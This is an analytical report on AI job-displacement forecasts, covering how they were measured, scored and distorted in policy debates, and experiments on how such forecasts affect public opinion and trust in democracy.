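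Employers were also naming AI as a leading reason for layoffs. Counts of such layoffs are unreliable because they depend on what companies choose to announce. A company that hired too many people or lost customers may prefer to blame AI, and one that fears bad publicity may deny that AI played a part. Some companies may also cut staff to pay for AI equipment, even though AI hasn't taken over anyone's work. The counts also leave out jobs that disappear when employers don't fill vacancies.

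Dixon instead asked workers, through the polling company YouGov, which surveyed 1,250 employed Americans between 30 July and 4 August 2026. About 3 percent said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023, 6 percent said they had found a kind of job that didn't exist before AI, and 9 percent said they had received a promotion they thought was related to AI. Between 3 and 4 percent were unsure about each question.

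Reporting this as AI creating twice as many jobs as it destroyed would distort the finding. The survey included only people with jobs, so it missed those whom AI had put out of work and who were still looking. It also relied on respondents to judge the cause, and workers who lose a job may not know why. The 3 percent is fewer than 40 respondents, all from an online panel that people choose to join.

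Fortune presented the 3 percent result as reassuring, but it is close to the pace in one of the best-known warnings. Spread over a little more than three and a half years, 3 percent is about 0.8 percent of workers a year. Goldman Sachs's forecast of 9 percent displaced over ten years works out to 0.9 percent a year. The survey can't confirm that forecast, which covers a later period.

Goldman's estimate of the net effect so far is much smaller, at about 16,000 fewer new jobs a month:

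16,000 × 12 = 192,000 a year, or about 0.1 percent of the workforce

This is consistent with the survey. Many people who lost a job found another, and AI may have helped create some of the new jobs, so the net effect on employment should be smaller than the number of people displaced.

The clearest signs of harm are among young people. Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers. In 2025, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reported that hiring of workers that age fell 13 percent at American companies that adopted AI, but that effects in Denmark were smaller than 1 percent.

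The 19 percent gap measures employment in the exposed group relative to the comparison group, so it doesn't show how much employment in the exposed group itself changed. If employment in the comparison group grew by 10 percent, employment in the exposed group would have fallen by about 11 percent (1.10 × 0.81 = 0.89). If the comparison group grew by 25 percent, the exposed group would have grown slightly too. The gap also doesn't show whether employers dismissed young people or just hired fewer of them.

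Broader data show no such pattern. *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, a November paper by Esposito and Zhang (2026), examined jobs created and destroyed at American workplaces up to the first quarter of 2026. Industries more exposed to language models were neither losing nor creating more jobs than less exposed ones. A problem confined to the youngest workers in some occupations might not show up in industry-wide totals.

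### The case that forecasters expect too little change

The completed tests of the rankings described above all end by 2021, before ChatGPT. They show that the alarms of the 2010s were exaggerated or premature, but they don't cover the technology people now worry about. Forecasts about that technology have mostly been too cautious.

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He found that the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The heads of AI companies, whom many people accuse of hype, were only a little too optimistic.

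| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics (Todd's own forecast) | 32 percent by the end of 2026 | 94 percent by September 2026 |
| Length of task that AI can complete 80 percent of the time, in human working hours | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
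| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem (AI researchers) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

These errors are large, and they occur in forecasts of revenue as well as of laboratory test results. If forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve and how much customers would spend on it, they may also be underestimating how fast employers will use it to replace people.

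Some forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. The survey's forecasts were mostly close, but its two clear misses, on computer use and on a cybersecurity test called Cybench, were also underestimates.

A low unemployment rate may also be poor evidence about what comes next, because job losses and new jobs arrive at different times. Esposito and Zhang studied the spread of computers in the United States. From 1982 to 1998, new firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms lost almost 1 million a year. By 1998, firms founded in 1978 or later employed 42 percent of workers on company payrolls. In the industries most exposed to automation, the losses came first. Firms that predated the computing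 boom were already well behind in those industries in 1982, and new firms had barely begun to make up the difference, so anyone judging the effect of computers on jobs that year would have seen the losses but hardly any of the gains.

Esposito and Zhang also built a model of how AI might affect paid hours. If AI suddenly makes existing work more efficient, hours fall by 4.6 percent at once, then recover as firms expand and new products arrive. If the same improvement spreads over seven years, hours fall by only a quarter of a percent. A drop that small would be easy to miss, so the lack of a clear decline in today's data is consistent with the model. They acknowledge that the data would look the same if AI had no effect on jobs.

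The model therefore gives no reason to worry less if adoption speeds up. It also gives a reason not to treat early losses as permanent, because official figures record new firms late and can overstate displacement for years. The later recovery is less certain than the early loss, because by 1998 the estimates for new firms in exposed industries were so imprecise that they could be due to chance.

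Past false alarms can't settle the question either. People feared mass unemployment from stocking frames in 1811, from machines in 1930 and from computers in the 1960s, and each time work moved elsewhere. But those are only a handful of cases, and in each one people could move to tasks that the machines couldn't do. If AI can learn new tasks as quickly as people can, workers may no longer have that option, and false alarms about weaker machines would then be weak evidence about AI.

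This is a serious argument, and the history can't refute it. But people also saw computers as a break with the past from the start, so readers should expect stronger evidence that AI is different.

The strongest reply is that most forecasters also expected no large effect on jobs by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. Employment changed roughly as they expected even though AI improved much faster. Either AI's abilities matter less for jobs than they seem to, or their effects take more than 18 months to appear. The optimists would be right in the first case, but only for a few more years in the second, and we can't tell from current data which is true. The record is a good reason to doubt predictions of mass unemployment within a year or two, but it is a poor guide to employment in the 2030s.

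### What experts expected in early 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarises the survey that produced the most detailed current forecasts. Between October 2025 and February 2026, researchers questioned 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

The economists expected AI to improve greatly but the economy to change little. They gave a 47 percent chance to a "moderate" scenario for 2030, in which AI can complete five-day coding tasks and partly run a research laboratory. They gave a 14 percent chance to a "rapid" scenario, in which it outperforms all humans at many tasks and can run a business as well as a competent chief executive. Yet the median respondent in every group expected labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, to fall only slightly by 2030. *Forecasting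 the Economic Effects of AI* describes that fall as consistent with demographic change.

They explained the contrast by pointing to shortages of energy and chips, and to earlier technologies such as electricity, which took decades to raise productivity. Some expected an ageing population and trade wars to cancel out part of the gains.

Under the rapid scenario, the economists expected labor force participation to fall from 62.6 percent in 2025 to 59.1 percent in 2030 and 55 percent in 2050. They were very unsure, with a typical range for 2050 of 45.5 to 61 percent. The Congressional Budget Office projects 62.2 percent for that year.

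If the economists have underestimated AI progress as much as the forecasters Todd scored, their 14 percent chance of rapid progress is too low. The survey also closed before much of the progress of 2026. But correcting this might not change their employment forecasts much. According to a thread quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), only 5.2 percent of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement about what AI will be able to do. Experts mainly disagreed about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and they can't settle that by looking at AI's scores on mathematics tests.

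Because these forecasts have dates, numbers and stated conditions, researchers will be able to score them in 2030. They are also easy to distort. "Economists predict AI will destroy 10 million jobs" would leave out both the 14 percent scenario and the year 2050. The thread that Marginal Revolution quotes contains a subtler change, as it glosses the fall in participation to 55 percent as "roughly 10 million fewer jobs". The Forecasting Research Institute gives 10 million as AI's share of the fall, which is about half. By its own conversion of 2.76 million people for each percentage point, the whole fall is about twice that:

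(62.6 − 55) × 2.76 million = about 21 million people

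## Judging whether a distorted forecast changed policy

Distorted forecasts matter most if governments act on them. Frey and Osborne's 47 percent figure appears in official reports from several countries, and the magazine New Statesman has linked it to Finland's trial of a basic income. But officials often cite a number to support something they would have done anyway, so finding it in a policy document doesn't show that it changed the policy.

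Three tests, each harder to pass than the one before, help to judge such claims:

1. *Citation.* Someone who made the decision, or argued for it, cited the number.
2. *Distortion.* That person gave the number a meaning the source doesn't support.
3. *Difference.* Without the number, the decision would have been different.

The difference test needs evidence about timing and motives. The citation has to come before the decision, and the evidence is stronger if the same people had rejected the policy until they saw the number. Blaming the distortion also requires showing that an accurate version would have led to a different decision. Suppose a minister funds retraining after reading that 47 percent of jobs "will disappear". If the minister would have done the same after reading that machines might be able to do those jobs, the policy changed because of the estimate and not because it was distorted.

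### Official uses of the 47 percent

The University of Oxford's *Informing policy by raising awareness of the societal and economic effects* contains the fullest list of official uses. The university wrote it for the Research Excellence Framework, a national assessment in which British universities earn funding partly by showing that their research had effects outside academia. The university therefore had a reason to present every citation as influence.

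The university claims more in the summary than in the details. In the summary, it writes that the Taylor Review, a 2017 inquiry into working practices for the British government, used Frey and Osborne's method and shaped the government's Good Work Plan. In the details, it writes only that the review cites their paper and recommends automation as "an area to watch". The university also lists the study by Arntz and colleagues as having "furthered" the Oxford work, but doesn't mention that they estimated only 9 percent of jobs were at high risk.

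President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers passes the citation test. It matched Frey and Osborne's score for each occupation to the occupation's median hourly wage, to see how automation might affect people on different incomes. This was reasonable because it compared occupations and didn't count lost jobs. The council then concluded that displaced workers would need "a robust training and education agenda", although nobody can tell from the scores how many workers employers will displace. The White House later proposed investing in AI, educating people for future jobs and helping workers through the transition, all of which an administration could propose without any estimate of automation.

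The university also lists the council's 2016 report as evidence that the research influenced "the 2014 Acts" on young people's skills, but a report published two years after the Acts is poor evidence of what led to them.

The Bank of England's chief economist used the same method in a 2015 speech to trade unionists, and estimated that up to 15 million British jobs and 80 million American jobs were at risk. New Statesman gives the Bank's British figure as 35 percent of jobs, which it says "would be impacted". Fifteen million was closer to half of all British jobs, so the magazine may have attributed another study's result to the Bank. The university names no decision that followed from the speech.

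Frey and Osborne helped the BBC build an online tool called "Will a robot take your job?", which had 1.3 million views on its first day in 2015 and 2 million within a week. The tool's scores estimate only whether a machine could do the work, so they don't predict whether a robot will take the job. The number of views shows how many people the tool reached, but not what they understood or did as a result.

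Germany offers the best evidence that the forecast made a real difference. The labour ministry commissioned an adaptation of Frey and Osborne's study to Germany, and the researchers looked at what individual workers do as well as at their occupations. The ministry could not have commissioned this adaptation without the original study, so its decision passes the difference test. But the decision was to examine the number more closely, as a careful government should. The ministry's 2016 white paper cited both studies and, much like the American and British governments, called for better skills.

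The evidence that the forecast influenced policy in Finland is weaker. New Statesman reports that Olli Kangas, one of the chief architects of the 2017–2018 basic income trial, cited Frey and Osborne's study. The magazine doesn't quote Kangas, so readers can't tell whether the number was distorted. It also says he cited the study during the trial, after the government had decided to hold it. Accepting the study's forecast doesn't necessarily mean supporting a basic income, either. In the same article, Frey argues that replacing existing welfare with a universal payment would increase inequality.

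### Andrew Yang's campaign figures

Andrew Yang, an entrepreneur, sought the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination on a promise to pay every American adult $1,000 a month. His launch video displayed the words "46.2 million will lose their jobs" (transcript in Democracy in Action, 2018). *The Freedom Dividend, Defined*, a campaign page by Yang2020, gives the forecast in three forms: one in three American workers are "at risk of losing their jobs" within 12 years, then a third of working Americans "will lose their job", and finally "one out of three Americans will lose their jobs", which, read literally, includes children and pensioners.

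Yang's campaign credited the forecast to "experts" and "the smartest people in the world". The most likely source is McKinsey's 2017 estimate that up to a third of US workers may need to change occupational category by 2030, since the share and the date match. A few months after Yang's video, *Don't Fear the Robots* credited a similar claim to McKinsey. If McKinsey was the source, Yang used its fastest scenario, presented a change of occupation as a lost job, and replaced "may" with "will". He also claimed that new jobs would not appear quickly enough, whereas McKinsey had found that there could be enough work under most scenarios.

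The 46.2 million figure fits less well. It is a third of about 139 million workers, but McKinsey projected a US workforce of 166 million. The campaign may have used a different workforce figure or another study.

Yang supported the forecast by claiming that automation had already eliminated 4 million manufacturing jobs in Ohio, Michigan, Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Iowa. Timm (2019), in *Andrew Yang's campaign is all about 'math'*, checked this against official data and found that the five states had lost about 1.09 million manufacturing jobs from all causes between 2000 and October 2016. The whole country had lost 4.9 million. To show that automation was to blame, the campaign cited a Ball State University study that attributed nearly 88 percent of manufacturing job losses between 2000 and 2010 to productivity. One of its authors told NPR that productivity also includes better-educated workers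 and more efficient processes, according to WABE's *Do Robots Or Trade Threaten American Workers More?*.

Candidates distorted the numbers, and so did a debate moderator. In October 2019, CNN's Erin Burnett cited a recent study and told the candidates that automation could cost the country about a quarter of its jobs within a decade. Her source was apparently a report from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. It had found that in about a quarter of jobs, existing technology could automate at least 70 percent of the tasks. Mark Muro, who co-wrote the report, told NPR that the question "distorted" the finding. The candidates were therefore debating remedies for a job loss that Brookings had not forecast.

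Yang's figures were distorted, at least if McKinsey was the source, but Yang lost the nomination and the United States didn't adopt a basic income. After the campaign ended, Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) repeated Yang's claim that technology "will deprive" one in three workers of their jobs "during the next 12 years". It attributed the claim to the campaign, but a reader could easily have counted the 12 years from 2021. According to Fore (2026), in *Ex–presidential candidate Andrew Yang warns that millions of white-collar workers will lose*, Yang made a new forecast in February 2026 that millions of white-collar jobs would be lost within 18 months, which means by August 2027.

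### The Senate staff's 97 million

In October 2025, staff working for Senator Bernie Sanders estimated that AI and automation could replace 97 million American jobs in ten years. They explain their method in the Senate HELP Committee minority staff's *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025):

1. They took 15,638 tasks from O\*NET, covering 774 occupations.
2. They asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, whether technology could automate each task within ten years. The possible answers were no, yes with a human involved, partially, or fully.
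3. They combined the answers into a score for each occupation, giving core tasks twice the weight of supplementary ones.
4. They converted each score into a percentage of employees displaced, multiplied it by the number employed in 2023, and added up the results.

The first three steps measure exposure, and the fourth treats that exposure as job loss without separately estimating cost, adoption or demand. The staff also didn't subtract new jobs, arguing that AI could take those too. Their total is more than six times Goldman Sachs's forecast of 15 million workers displaced over ten years, which also leaves out new jobs.

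The staff's table contains what looks like a smaller mistake. Dividing the jobs replaced by the percentage replaced gives the number of people employed:

1,574,601 ÷ 0.40 = about 3.9 million home health aides
973,098 ÷ 0.25 = about 3.9 million personal care aides

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a combined employment figure for these two occupations, so the staff probably counted the same 3.9 million people twice. This would inflate the total by 1 to 1.6 million jobs.

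The staff acknowledged some of the weaknesses. They wrote that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and that the analysis has "all the inherent limitations of ChatGPT". They described the result as "one potential future" in which corporations push ahead aggressively, which makes it a scenario. But they also labelled their tables "ChatGPT's prediction", and their choice of verb varies. The text uses "replace", the title uses "destroy", and the press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*, uses "eliminate".

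Axios' *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds* (2025) kept the report's "could" and ten-year period, and disclosed that the analysis was based on ChatGPT. Reporters had little need to exaggerate, because the staff who wrote the report had already treated exposure to AI as job loss. Comparing the story with the report would show no serious distortion, but this test can't catch a mistake in the report itself.

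The staff wrote that Goldman Sachs predicted the worldwide "loss" of 300 million full-time jobs, but Goldman's economists had written that AI could expose the equivalent of that many jobs to automation. The staff also put the Axios reporters' paraphrase of Dario Amodei's warning in quotation marks, as if the wording were Amodei's.

Fox 29's *Senate report warns AI could eliminate 100M American jobs in next decade* claimed that the estimate was "spurring Democrats to push for a 'robot tax'", which implies that the estimate passes the difference test. But the tax proposal and the estimate appear in the same document, so the story doesn't show that one led to the other. The Senate staff made nine proposals, including a 32-hour week, paid family leave and a ban on share buybacks. They defended most of them with long-standing complaints about pay, pensions and inequality, which would still apply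 if the estimate of 97 million lost jobs were wrong.

### The 2026 midterms and layoff reporting

AI became a campaign issue in the 2026 midterm elections. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and state governors' races with advertisements about holding technology companies to account, and only two such advertisements by Democrats and their allies from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns on this issue and urged Democrats to keep running the advertisements. It argued that campaigns test their messages before paying to broadcast them, but testing shows only that the campaigns expected the messages to work. The most common themes were data centres, the cost of living and political corruption. Curi (2026), in *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz*, reported another $4 million of Democratic spending on AI advertisements in four House races. None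 of this shows that a job forecast, distorted or not, influenced the campaigns.

A clearer example comes from Congress, where Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley announced a bill in November 2025 that would make large companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs every quarter. In the announcement, *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2025), Hawley says "experts project" that AI could push unemployment as high as 10 to 20 percent "in the next five years". The range and period match Amodei's warning, which is almost certainly their source. If so, Hawley attributed one executive's warning to "experts" and presented a possible scenario as a projection. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) repeated the quotation in December 2026. By then, "the next five years" seemed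 to run to 2031.

The bill therefore passes the citation and distortion tests, but probably not the difference test. Warner argued for it by saying that "good policy starts with good data", and Sara Jacobs, who co-leads the House version, said that nobody yet knows when or how much AI will change the workforce. Someone who thought Amodei's figures were far too high would have just as much reason to collect the data. In March 2026, senators also asked for questions about AI in the main federal labour surveys, according to Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026).

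Three states have acted on AI-related layoffs. New York has asked employers since 2025 to disclose whether AI contributed to a mass layoff. Giella reports that no employer cited AI in the following year, although one firm attributed more than 142,000 job cuts announced nationally in 2026 to AI. Connecticut's disclosure rule took effect in October 2026, and California's will in July 2027. According to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026), California's law leaves the penalties and the 60-day notice period unchanged. The state politicians Giella quotes mention workers' right to know and the need to regulate AI, but give no forecast.

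| Case | Cited? | Distorted? | Made a difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama's economic advisers | Yes | Mostly not | Not shown |
| Bank of England speech | Yes | Not by the Bank, on Oxford's account | No decision named |
| BBC tool | Yes | In the title | No decision named |
| German labour ministry | Yes | Not shown | Yes, it led to a further study |
| Finland's basic income trial | Reported | Unknown | Not shown |
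| Yang's campaign | Probably, from McKinsey | Yes, if so | No basic income followed |
| Senate staff's proposals | Yes | Yes, for Goldman's figure | Not shown |
| Warner and Hawley's bill | Yes | Yes | Unlikely |
| State disclosure rules | Not in the statements quoted | Does not apply | Does not apply |

A forecast marked "Not shown" may still have had an effect. Officials rarely record what they would have done without a particular number, and a widely repeated number may influence them without appearing in any document.

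### Experiments on what voters want

Forecasts could also affect policy indirectly, by changing what voters ask for. Experiments can test this better than case studies can, because researchers randomly assign what each participant reads.

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by an invented politician, and others read nothing. Among those who read nothing, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation, and 45 percent were willing to sign one of three petitions. The statements changed these shares as follows, in percentage points:

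| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |

The paper's subtitle, "Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential", applies only to the balanced and optimistic statements. The pessimistic statement, which most resembles an alarming forecast, made people more supportive of intervention and no less willing to sign a petition. Only about 3 percent of participants went on to sign one, and the researchers couldn't link those signatures to the statements.

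Participants' wish for intervention was also vague, since all three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the differences in policy views had disappeared.

Battiston and colleagues tried to explain why politicians avoided the subject, but advertisements from 2026 suggest that this has changed. Their introduction also contains a familiar distortion, citing Frey and Osborne as an example of experts who forecast "large scale job loss in the near future".

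For *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, announced by UC Merced (2025), Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024. They told some that AI capable of replacing workers in many professions would arrive, varying only the date (2026, 2030 or 2060), and gave a control group no date. The dates hardly changed support for retraining, a basic income and other policies. Only the 2060 date significantly increased worry about losing a job, perhaps because people found it more believable.

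UC Merced headed its longer article about the study *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), but the study didn't show that. It found that giving people a date changed their worries very little, which could also happen if they were already worried.

Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia studied how using ChatGPT, rather than reading a forecast, affected people's policy preferences. In *Rage Against the Machine? Generative AI Use, Subjective Risk, and Policy Preferences* (2024), they asked 1,041 British adults with ChatGPT accounts to do three work tasks, and encouraged about half of them to use ChatGPT. The encouraged group felt no more at risk of losing their own jobs and liked AI more, but they also supported more generous social policies. The researchers attribute this to people expecting to gain from AI themselves and worrying about others who might not.

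### Why the results differ

The experiments changed different things. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, a politician described the effects of AI and also promised policies to deal with them, so some participants may have been agreeing with the promise. Participants given only a date had no policy proposal to agree with. Using ChatGPT shows people what it can do, which may affect them more than reading about it. Haslberger and colleagues also describe earlier work by Zhang, in which information about automation changed people's beliefs about the risk but not which policies they wanted.

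The questions differed too. It's easier to agree that politicians should "intervene" than to support a specific tax or benefit. In another experiment that Haslberger and colleagues review, information about the risks of technology increased support for slowing technology down, but not for compensating the people it harms. Questions about compensation alone would have shown no effect.

Sample size may explain part of the gap. If Menon and Zhang's four groups were equal, each had about 610 people. On a yes-or-no question that 64 percent answer with yes, the margin of error for the difference between two groups is:

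1.96 × √(2 × 0.64 × 0.36 ÷ 610) = 0.054, or about 5 percentage points

The balanced statement had an effect of 4 points, and an effect that large could easily go unnoticed in a study of that size. The margin in the larger experiment was about half as wide.

People may also have had firm views already. Before reading anything, 66 percent of Battiston and colleagues' control group expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, so many participants had little room to become more pessimistic. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) suggests that opinion is unsettled because models differ widely on which jobs are vulnerable. Both could be true if most people expect job losses but have no clear idea who will lose their jobs.

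None of these experiments compares an accurate version of a forecast with a distorted one. They vary the tone, the date or people's experience of AI, so they can't show how much support for a policy depends on an error. A direct test could tell one group that Goldman forecasts AI could displace 15 million American workers over ten years and expects new jobs to replace the lost ones. A second group would read that AI will eliminate 15 million jobs, and a third would read nothing. The difference between the first two groups would measure the effect of the distortion, and comparing the first group with the third would show whether the accurate forecast had any effect. Researchers would also need to test officials and legislators, who may know more than the public and have advisers to check the number.

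### The costs of preparing for the wrong number

An inflated forecast can waste money and draw attention away from other causes of job loss. When Burnett asked the candidates about automation, Senator Elizabeth Warren answered that bad trade policy was the main cause of lost jobs. The economist David Autor and co-authors, whose work NPR cited, attribute up to 40 percent of the manufacturing losses between 2000 and 2007 to trade with China. A government that blamed automation for all of those losses would have neglected trade.

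A reassuring forecast can leave people without help. In a statement to senators, Rob Atkinson of ITIF, the Washington think tank, wrote that "virtually all scholarly studies find no net negative effect on employment" from technology that raises productivity. Atkinson added that outside recessions the Federal Reserve ensures full employment, even if AI is automating tasks. Even if AI causes no net job losses, a net figure doesn't show how displaced workers fare. Muro told NPR that the United States "does a terrible job" of helping people change jobs. The effect of a reassuring forecast is also harder to trace, because it may be that nobody proposes a programme to help. The three tests will therefore tend to find more harm from alarming forecasts than from reassuring ones, even if the two do equal damage.

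Which mistake costs more depends on the policy. Suppose a retraining place costs $10,000, and a displaced worker without one loses $30,000 in earnings that the training would have saved.

| Places funded | Workers who need one | Cost of the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 15 million | 5 million | 10 million unused places × $10,000 = $100 billion |
| 5 million | 15 million | 10 million workers × ($30,000 − $10,000) = $200 billion |

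With these invented figures, preparing too little costs twice as much as preparing too much. If training saved each worker only $15,000, preparing too little would cost $50 billion, half the cost of preparing too much. Retraining may well achieve less than hoped. Yang's campaign cited a federal programme in which only 37 percent of participants ended up working in the field they had trained for.

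Governments can rely less on forecasts by choosing policies that adjust to what happens. Unemployment insurance pays out more when more people lose their jobs, regardless of the forecast, and better layoff data would show sooner whether to expand other help. Large commitments that are hard to reverse, such as a permanent payment to every adult, depend much more on the forecast being right. A government considering one because of a headline number should first find out what that number measures.

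## Judging whether a distorted forecast changed public trust

Even if no law changes, exaggerated job forecasts might make people trust experts and institutions less. This is hard to check because writers use "trust", or its loss, for at least four different things:

- *pessimism about jobs*, when people expect AI to leave fewer of them
- *trust in democratic institutions*, when people believe that the political system works and is worth taking part in
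- *trust in forecasters and the press*, when people are inclined to believe the next forecast they read
- *private choices*, when people change careers or hiring plans because of a forecast.

Trust in forecasters and optimism about jobs can move in opposite directions. Someone who believes an alarming forecast may become more pessimistic because they trust the forecaster. After several false alarms, the same person might trust forecasters less and stop worrying. A poll about optimism therefore isn't evidence about trust in forecasters.

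### Pessimism about jobs

In two polls a year apart, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked American adults whether advances in AI would probably bring "a decrease in the number of job opportunities for people", an increase, or not much of a difference.

| Answer | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decrease | 56 percent | 70 percent |
| Increase | 13 percent | 7 percent |
| Not much of a difference | 24 percent | 18 percent |
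| Don't know or no answer | 7 percent | 5 percent |

The March poll covered 1,397 people and had a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points, according to the press release, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If the April margin was similar, the margin for the difference between the two polls is:

√(3.3² + 3.3²) = 4.7 percentage points

The rise of 14 points is therefore real. But the 70 percent is not a count of people misled by headlines. The question doesn't specify a date or the size of the decrease, so someone who expects slightly fewer openings gives the same answer as someone who expects mass unemployment. Goldman's economists could defend two of the answers, since they estimate that AI is slowing job growth now but expect new jobs to make up for the losses in the long run.

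Americans worry less about their own jobs, and that worry did not rise steadily as the headlines accumulated. In May 2023, two months after Goldman published its 300 million figure, 24 percent of employed adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their job obsolete. The share was 21 percent in 2025 and 30 percent in March 2026.

Pessimism also depends on how researchers ask. When asked directly, 66 percent of Battiston and colleagues' control group expected fewer jobs. When people described the likely effect of automation and AI in their own words, only 37 percent of the answers were pessimistic, while 30 percent amounted to "don't know", 23 percent were balanced and 11 percent were optimistic. *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* reports a similar split, with 37.5 percent of respondents expecting a range of economic harms, 33.5 percent expecting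 AI to complement workers' skills, and the rest sceptical or unsure. Many people who tell a pollster that they expect fewer jobs may not have a firm view.

Experts and the public can also appear closer or further apart depending on the question asked. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, for example, both groups expected only a slight fall in labour force participation by 2030.

The public knows little about the technology. In Battiston and colleagues' control group, only about 12 percent of people guessed the number of industrial robots per 1,000 workers in their country to within five, and most guessed too high. This could be because they have absorbed exaggerated accounts of automation, but people might overestimate any unfamiliar statistic.

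Quinnipiac's polls don't show that headlines caused the 14-point rise, because much else changed in the same year. Dario Amodei gave his warning about entry-level jobs in May 2025, but AI also improved, and the share of Americans who had used it to research a topic rose from 37 to 51 percent. Opinion also worsened on questions that weren't about jobs. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good rose from 44 to 55 percent for daily life, and from 54 to 64 percent for education. Job forecasts can't easily explain why people think AI is bad for schools, so a general turn against AI could account for much of the rise.

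Researchers can separate these causes by randomly choosing who reads a forecast. Menon and Zhang gave some groups different arrival dates for AI and gave another group no date. The dates hardly changed beliefs about when jobs would disappear. Taken together, the groups that saw a date were modestly more concerned about unemployment from technology than the group that saw none. One forecast can apparently increase worry a little, but the experiment can't show the effect of years of similar headlines. UC Merced got its own researchers' finding backwards in one place, stating that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, when only the most distant date had a significant effect.

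### Trust in democratic institutions

Armin Granulo, Andreas Raff and Christoph Fuchs provide the most direct evidence on democracy in *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (2026), published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. They began with a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. People who thought AI replaces jobs were less satisfied with democracy and less engaged in political questions about technology than those who thought it creates jobs. Both differences remained after the researchers accounted for political views, social background and attitudes to technology.

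The survey is older than its publication date suggests. It appears to be a Eurobarometer, one of the European Union's regular opinion polls, from April and May 2021, because *Belief in science-related conspiracy theories is not just a matter of knowledge* describes that poll with exactly the same number of respondents. Respondents could have read about the 47 percent or 800 million forecasts, but not about any forecast that followed ChatGPT.

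A survey also can't show whether distrust or the expectation of job losses came first. People who already distrust the political system may expect it to handle AI badly and therefore expect more job losses. To test for a causal effect, Granulo and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,202 people in the United Kingdom and repeated it with 1,200 in the United States. An earlier version of the paper, listed on Sciety, relied on a single American experiment with 400 people. Participants read about a future in which AI either eliminates more jobs than it creates or creates more than it eliminates. Those who read about job losses reported a greater erosion of trust in democracy and were less willing to engage politically with future AI developments.

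The size of the effect is less clear. ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy* calls it "very large" without giving a figure, and neither the abstract nor the universities' press releases give one. Anyone repeating that label should include the figure. Participants were also responding to an imagined future, so their answers may partly describe how they would feel if it came true rather than a loss of trust today.

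The experiments compared a pessimistic text with an optimistic one and had no group that read a neutral text or none. The result therefore can't show whether the pessimistic text lowered trust or the optimistic text raised it. In an invented example, people rate their trust in democracy from 0 to 100:

| | Read nothing | "AI replaces jobs" | "AI creates jobs" | Difference between the texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
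| Alarm lowers trust | 50 | 44 | 50 | 6 |
| Reassurance raises trust | 50 | 50 | 56 | 6 |

Without the first column, the two cases look identical. In the second case, alarming headlines would do no harm to trust at all.

No participants read a corrected forecast, and an accurate but gloomy forecast might lower trust just as much as a distorted one. In the University of Vienna release, Granulo suggests that "targeted communication" could change people's beliefs by stressing that democratic choices can shape how AI affects work. That is plausible, but neither the release nor the paper reports a test of such a message.

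Battiston and colleagues' results on petitions seem to show the opposite, since the optimistic statement made people less willing to sign one and the pessimistic statement did not. The results may differ because their participants also read about an invented politician who promised to protect workers, which gave readers of the pessimistic statement something to support. A description of job losses with no remedy may make politics seem pointless. This is only a guess, because Granulo and colleagues didn't study the psychological mechanism.

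The publicity for the study changed its meaning. The Vienna release and LMU's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026), from Granulo's university in Munich, both describe a causal link in which "the stronger this perception, the more dissatisfied people are with democracy". That pattern comes from the survey. The experiments compared only two texts, so they can't show what happens as the belief gets stronger.

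Both releases also state that a majority of people believe AI displaces more work than it creates. ScienceBlog gives the average answer as 3.16 on a five-point scale and calls this "well above the neutral midpoint", but the midpoint is 3. That average indicates a slight lean towards pessimism and doesn't by itself establish a majority. ScienceBlog then asks readers to imagine skipping local elections, although the study, which examined how alarming claims affect democracy, included questions about engagement with AI policy and not about voting.

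### Trust in forecasters and the press

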